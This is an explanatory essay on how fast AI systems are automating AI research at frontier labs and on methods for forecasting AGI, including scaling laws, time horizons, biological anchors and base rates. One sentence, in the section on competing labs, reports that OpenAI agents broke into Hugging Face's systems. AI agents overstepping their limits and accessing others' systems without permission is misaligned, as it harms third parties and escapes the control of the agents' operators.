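Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automated AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of this work its model Claude performs. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

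According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from a sample of about 15,000 tasks found in its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

Claude therefore both did the work and judged it, which Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists among the method's limits. There is also no standard for such measurements, so another company's 26% could mean something quite different. The index may still show a real increase if Anthropic applied the same method each time. Slightly generous judging would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

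But an index of tasks doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The actual gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

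Claude's research judgement also seems to have improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Choosing experiments well matters for the argument in *AI 2027* because it can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data. AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect 15 months later, though reproducing a result takes less judgement than finding one.

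### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put the gain in research productivity per index point at 9%, below the 15% that would make progress sustain itself. They got the threshold from three quantities whose product has to be above 1. One is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Another is the 6.5-point figure from Epoch AI's index. The remaining quantity is how much one extra index point raises research productivity, which must therefore exceed

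1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15%.

To estimate that remaining quantity, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), below the 15% threshold. Staff would have had to report a more than ninefold gain to reach it. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

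The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return to research becomes ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the survey's 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably also grown more than threefold a year recently, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation suggests that the feedback may be near the threshold, either above or below it.

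Two of the paper's authors were similarly cautious in a July 2026 note. They didn't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR (2026), which published the note, describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its main research.

A year earlier, forecasters had considered a large acceleration unlikely. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

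### The change between September and November

In September 2026 Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its models' capabilities. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical and asked that month where the "intelligence explosion" was. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on a test built from the company's real research tasks. He could reasonably expect improvement there if AI had been transforming research. But a flat score on one test is weak evidence about a whole company, because its researchers may be getting help with other tasks.

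METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added important new evidence on 5 November, based on unusually extensive access to the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives its main figures. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would be enough to speed up progress at least 1.5 times, because it accounted for more than half of the increase from 1 to 2.

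The estimate is surprising because public models had stayed close to their earlier trend. thezvi explains that the difference came from unreleased models. Adding recent internal models to the data raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The effect of adding internal models also suggests that rankings of public models, including the seven-week stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, could fail to show a company's lead in unreleased models.

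Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Even so, METR's November assessment deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier self-assessments. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its findings on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions. METR had better access for the November assessment and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions.

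Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires capabilities to be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks the company has already crossed it. She may well be right if the central estimate is accurate, but the range starts at 1.3, which is below the threshold.

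Progress at twice the old rate may be temporary, and it doesn't show that r is above 1. Extra chips probably caused some of the increase, and AI tools could have doubled the pace once without continuing to raise it. According to thezvi, METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The best evidence would be another measurement in six months or a year, particularly if it separated the effects of better AI from those of more chips.

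Such evidence may come late or not at all. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It notes that almost all information about automated research comes from what companies choose to release.

### Whether rivals automate at the same time

If one company automates its research and the others don't, even a twofold speed-up matters. Suppose the leader's index score rises by 30 points a year and its rival's by 15. After six months the leader has gained an extra 7.5 points, equal to six months of the rival's progress. After a year the extra gain is 15 points, or a full year of the rival's progress. Leads that long would far exceed recent ones.

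If the leading project and its rival speed up together, the lead stays the same in months. The gap in ability at any moment gets wider, but the rival still reaches the same level soon afterwards.

Most of the evidence suggests that the frontier companies are automating at the same time. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says all the major American ones have begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering, and predicts that their effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given moment in August. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI published an update in early September on its efforts to automate research. OpenAI said then that, by its own measurements, it had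 an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

The companies also sell many of the tools they use. Competitors can subscribe to a coding agent soon after its release, so the company that built it has an exclusive advantage only while it keeps the agent internal. That advantage grows with the speed of research. Holding the agent back for two months gives the company a lead of half a doubling if software doubles every four months, but two doublings if it doubles every month.

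Companies with similar tools may still get different results. A company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and one with slightly better models may learn more from each experiment. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps in capability during an acceleration. Large gaps are most likely if r is above 1 and little knowledge spreads between companies. If r is below 1, the leader runs into diminishing returns sooner, and its rivals tend to catch up.

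A pause would also set a company back further in a faster race. A company that stops for two weeks falls behind by about 8% if software doubles every four months, but by about 38% if it doubles monthly. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would only change who leads, so Anthropic wants a system that several companies and countries can verify.

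Researchers from competing companies also take the possibility of rapid automation seriously. In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others discussed tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach that point within weeks of each other, automation will shorten the time to AGI without giving either company a long lead.

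Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For now, at least, the company evidently expects that knowledge of how it automates research would spread quickly and be useful to whoever got it.

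## Predicting AGI from trends in compute and capability

When several companies are only months apart, a forecaster can ignore their order and predict how fast the whole group is moving, which is easier than predicting any one company. Suppose 100 firms each plan to spend $1 billion on AI chips, and each typically misses its plan by 30%. If their errors are independent, the total typically misses by 30% ÷ √100, or 3%. With four firms the typical miss is 15%, though very large companies partly make up for this by announcing their budgets and building data centres that outsiders can see. Real errors aren't independent, however, because the firms buy from the same chip makers and depend on the same investors. A war over Taiwan or a market crash would upset all their plans at once.

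To predict a date for AGI from trends in compute and capability, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute the available money will buy, how far that compute will reduce a model's errors in training, how well the model will then do on tests, and which test results would amount to AGI. The earlier estimates have been much more reliable than the later ones.

### From money to compute

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010. This growth continued even as the methods and the leading company changed several times. It is fairly easy to predict a year or two ahead, because companies order chips and electricity long before they use them.

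Longer forecasts have to account for limits on spending. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If it increased that 2.5-fold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for hardware spending, it would spend about $780 billion in 2029. That is more than Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Spending growth has to slow at some point, and forecasters disagree about when.

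### From compute to training loss

A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in the work that produced the Chinchilla rule, fitted this formula to the results of several hundred training runs:

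L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B set the size of the errors that come from having too small a model and too little data, while a and b set how quickly those errors shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For their own model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

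1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Doubling both the parameters and the data takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.89. Researchers at Epoch AI later found mistakes in the fit and got different constants, but a curve of the same shape still matched the data well.

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished by fitting a simpler curve of this kind to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This remains the best example of a successful forecast in the chain from money to AGI.

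The formula's constants change when developers change the method or the mixture of data. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The second slope must rest on only a few models, so it is less certain than the first.

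OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who presents the data in the paper, expects important new abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76. The remaining 0.06 to reach 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one, so a forecaster who had extrapolated from the old rate would have been badly wrong within a year.

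Forecasts based on compute alone would also have missed this gain if it came from better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, prefers loss to compute as a measure of progress.

### From loss to particular abilities

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Performance was harder to predict on a test of "hindsight neglect", in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise even though it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 did very well.

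Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time, while the version with 175 billion was right about 80% of the time.

Some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the test. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model must get every one right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 90% per digit, it scores 59%. The ability has improved steadily, and a forecaster who tracked accuracy per digit would have expected the higher score. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023.

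In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and another group of colleagues found a problem that better scoring doesn't fully solve. A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no wrong answer more than 25% gets the question right. A larger model might give the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, and get the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how probability will shift among particular wrong answers, and the overall loss contains little information about that.

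OpenAI's experience in 2026 was similar. Its model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when its loss reached about 0.76, on open problems that the company had been giving to its models for more than a year. Pachocki writes that nobody could have clearly foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss, and he says he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70.

Models' abilities can also improve while their loss hardly changes. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code and GPT-4 about 0.91, a drop of 0.08. The line that Cotra and Denain fitted falls by less than 0.09 from 2022 to early 2026, so the loss seems to have fallen little further for nearly three years after GPT-4. Yet reasoning models appeared in those years and greatly improved at mathematics and programming. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower the loss at all.

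### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra avoided the problem of predicting test scores by going straight from compute to a date. In 2020, when she worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" with the methods of the day. By this she meant AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Since nobody knew the amount, she used comparisons with biology, called anchors:

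- The lowest was the computing a human brain does from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The highest was all the computing that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- Several others lay between these, including estimates for a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

Cotra weighted the anchors to estimate the probability that any given amount of compute would be enough to train transformative AI. She then used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to forecast how much compute the largest project could afford each year. She took the chance of transformative AI by a given year to be the chance that this project could afford the required compute by then. Her median estimate was about 2050.

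The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so the growth rate matters a great deal. Cotra assumed that chip prices and the compute needed for a given result would each halve roughly every two and a half years. Together, these trends would let the same budget buy 1.7 times as much effective compute each year, so once spending stops growing, each power of ten would take about four years. Genewein and colleagues now estimate tenfold annual growth, which would cover a power of ten in one year.

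Compute above the lowest anchor, the lifetime estimate, has not been enough to produce transformative AI. GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times that estimate, and was not transformative. This doesn't refute Byrnes, who expects a brain-like method to need far less compute than the methods Cotra had in mind, but it shows that a comparison with the brain tells us little unless the method is comparable too.

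In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had begun to picture AI automating research first, which is a lower bar. The next year Tom Davidson extended the model so that AI could speed up its own development. Most of these changes brought the dates closer, but there has never been much evidence for the central guess about how much compute is enough.

### Measures that join many tests

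Scores on a single test are of little use for long forecasts. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, we can't forecast scores for the AIs of 2035 because nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge them. Researchers have therefore tried to put many tests on one scale.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the difficulty of the test, D:

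score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

Here s is how sharply scores rise once capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from many models' results. Results from models that have taken both an old test and a new one place the two tests on the same scale, so the scale can continue after AI has mastered the old test.

The index has been unusually steady. The earlier trend predicted GPT-6 Astra's score to within two points, although the slope had steepened in 2024. The slope may have steepened again inside the companies. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate.

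METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Some sceptics disagree about the role of money, and *Iron Makes Iron* cites their observation that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its capabilities. METR and the sceptics could both be right, because a company can use much of its new compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Nobody has established which score on the index would count as AGI.

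METR's time horizon has more intuitive units. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same ones. For each model it then fitted a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour ones.

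The choice of tasks affects the trend. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend line became steeper because estimated time horizons fell for some earlier models and rose for some later ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

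### From 16 hours to a month of work

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

doublings away. The date then depends on which part of the past a forecaster extends:

| Doubling time | Basis | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 figures, models since 2024 | 10 months | January 2027 |
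| 4 months | Several later estimates | 13 to 14 months | Spring 2027 |
| 196 days | METR's January 2026 figures, models since 2019 | 22 months | January 2028 |

The starting point is doubtful. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using, too few of which were long enough to distinguish strong models from one another. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

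The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months if horizons double every four months.

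A steady doubling time may still be misleading, because going from two-minute to four-minute tasks may not be as hard as going from two-hour to four-hour tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling is equally hard. For AI, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and then rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who includes the easy stretch in the trend will overestimate later progress.

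The recent rate may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. The acceleration METR reported at Anthropic suggests that the slowdown had not begun by October.

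METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. AI could therefore reach a month-long time horizon on checkable software tasks on schedule and still be unable to do a researcher's job for a month.

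### Tests and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four- to eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. In October the agents still failed more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks, seven months after another company's model had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tests.

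The same figures also show that the length of task the agents could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. The agents did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than on two- to four-hour tasks in March.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents can handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

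The gap between the time horizons for real work and for tests matters much more to forecasts if it is widening, as Naam claims. If the horizon is three hours for real work and 16 hours on tests, real work is 2.4 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about ten months, which would barely change a forecast for the 2030s if it stayed fixed. If the gap keeps growing, the trend in real work is slower, which could add many years to the forecast. Naam's data cover only a few months, which is too short a period to show whether the gap will keep growing.

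### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. On four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts, so general forecasting skill evidently did not make up for following the field less closely.

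People who followed the trends closely also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

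Another group used data up to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. They expected about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks, but progress seems to have come several years earlier than forecast.

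*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake in its early predictions, expecting measurable progress to be too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that this progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario was published in April 2025 and had the rapid takeoff beginning 21 months after publication, in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would begin after about 32 months, in December 2027, and at 75%, after 28 months, in August 2027. Both calculations assume that the ratio stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading a scenario they had helped write.

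METR then reported on Anthropic, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress there to 1.7 times its rate without AI. This was five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, so the scenario had overestimated progress on measurable tests but underestimated the acceleration from automated research. The group's own forecasting model also failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November at under 4%.

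### The dates people give now

Lifland and colleagues all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Automating all white-collar work is a higher standard than the usual definition of AGI because it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything.

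These dates have moved quickly. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he reduced his estimate of the horizon such a system would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings of the horizon, or about six months, from the forecast.

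The November forecast combines several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on automation give late 2027, and its staff's reports of their productivity give mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from the same company, and METR's heavily redacted report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. They also filtered their old model to keep only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave February 2027. That estimate was very unlikely under the old model, so this date comes from the model's most unusual combinations of assumptions.

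In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

The online forecasting platform Metaculus has separate questions for weaker and stronger systems. Its "weakly general AI" has to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its "first general AI system" also has to assemble a complicated model car, which requires robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets its standard at AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

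| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
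| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of all occupations | 2116 |

The institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so its median of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance by then. The two AI Impacts dates are 69 years apart, even though machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Many respondents can't have held consistent views about both, so neither date is easy to take literally. The AI Impacts survey also predates reasoning models.

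### Why the dates are decades apart

Definitions explain less of the spread than one might expect. If AGI requires a horizon of 100 working years, or about 200,000 hours, the horizon must double 13.6 times from 16 hours. That would take four and a half years at four months per doubling and a little over seven at METR's long-run rate, so even this extreme standard would be met in 2030 or 2033. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must think that the trend will slow or that it measures the wrong thing.

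A large slowdown could produce such dates. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year. If spending stopped growing, and better chips and methods together increased effective compute by only Cotra's figure of 1.7-fold a year, each doubling of the horizon would take about four times as long, assuming that every doubling requires the same multiple of effective compute. The 13.6 doublings would then take about 19 years instead of four and a half, ending in 2045. Automated research has the opposite effect because it makes methods improve faster, and the forecasters with the earliest dates give it the most weight.

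Other people doubt that any horizon is long enough to indicate AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether a finite horizon would correspond even to a fully automated programmer, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. People who think current models lack an essential ability, such as learning on the job, have a stronger doubt. They think the horizon could keep doubling on software tasks for years and AGI would still require a discovery that the trend doesn't capture.

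## Predicting a breakthrough that no trend shows

If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, trends in compute and capability might not show it coming at all. A method that doesn't work yet has no test scores to extrapolate, and progress towards it may look flat until it succeeds. A forecaster then has to rely on expert judgement and base rates, or look for the project itself.

### Whether there will be a fire alarm

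In 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI will convince everyone that it is near. He took the idea of the fire alarm from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people stay seated mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is.

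The essay also argues that even experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is, which matters more for forecasting. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before his own reactor did it. Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts judge from what they know themselves. If they can't see how to build something, it feels equally distant whether it is decades away or already running in another laboratory. He thinks confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

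He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored 50 to 60%. Within months a new result came close to 70%, and by 2019 language models had reached about 90%.

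Yudkowsky chose cases in which the pessimists were wrong. His point is that outsiders can't tell beforehand which expert to believe. In 1939, Leo Szilard, who worked at the same university as Fermi, took the chain reaction seriously enough to have Einstein warn President Roosevelt. An official who asked both men would have received opposite answers.

Grace (2021) disputes the comparison with fires, because people often ignore alarms too. In one rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. She thinks societies usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. A commenter on her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, offered the world's response to COVID-19 as a counterexample, and Grace doubts that the process is obviously good enough for AI. Her account also assumes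 that outsiders can see the evidence as it builds up, but they may not be able to if a small team has the crucial idea.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni expected clearer warnings. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises his 2020 list of "canaries", which included self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* objected that he had no data on the order in which these abilities would arrive. Programs had already done well on the original Winograd schemas, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but neither development showed how many years remained before AGI. A new method might also skip the canaries, or pass them all within months if it develops as quickly as Byrnes expects.

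Language models have given more warning than Yudkowsky's essay suggests. Some researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when an AI seemed smart in conversation, and Yudkowsky thought such an AI would already be AGI. A later commenter on the essay found ChatGPT smart in conversation and asked whether it was already an AGI. It wasn't, because an AGI would match capable people at nearly all cognitive work and ChatGPT couldn't, so the sign came before AGI. But Yudkowsky was right that people would still argue about the signs, since forecasters who can all see the same models give dates for AGI decades apart.

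### Laplace's rule

Another commenter compared a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls stays at 20 until the 1 comes up, so an observer would see no sign that it was close. With AGI, nobody knows how many sides the die has, and each failure is some evidence that it has more.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for this situation. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and that we start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is

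1 ÷ (n + 2).

This is the same as imagining one success and one failure before the count begins, and then taking the share of successes. AI research is usually dated from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years without AGI give a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for the next year. For the next ten years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

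The chance of at least one success is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains why this is too high. The same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of AI research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a rule that starts out far too optimistic is still too optimistic after 70 failures. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. The chance for the first ten years rises to 99% if we count months instead of years, and falls to 83% if we count two-year periods.

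Davidson therefore chooses the starting chance separately. If it is 1/N and the rest of Laplace's method stays the same, the chance of success in the next k years is

k ÷ (N + n + k − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. Davidson prefers values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten years is 5.6% if N is 100, 2.6% if it is 300 and 0.9% if it is 1,000.

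Davidson's evidence for this range includes eleven ambitious scientific and technical goals that took a median of 75 years to reach. The list includes only goals that people eventually reached, so it probably makes such goals look easier than they are. Davidson calls all his arguments for the range fairly weak.

Past failure makes little difference to these estimates. With N = 300, seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who uses this method and still thinks AGI is very unlikely soon must therefore believe that AGI already looked extremely hard in 1956.

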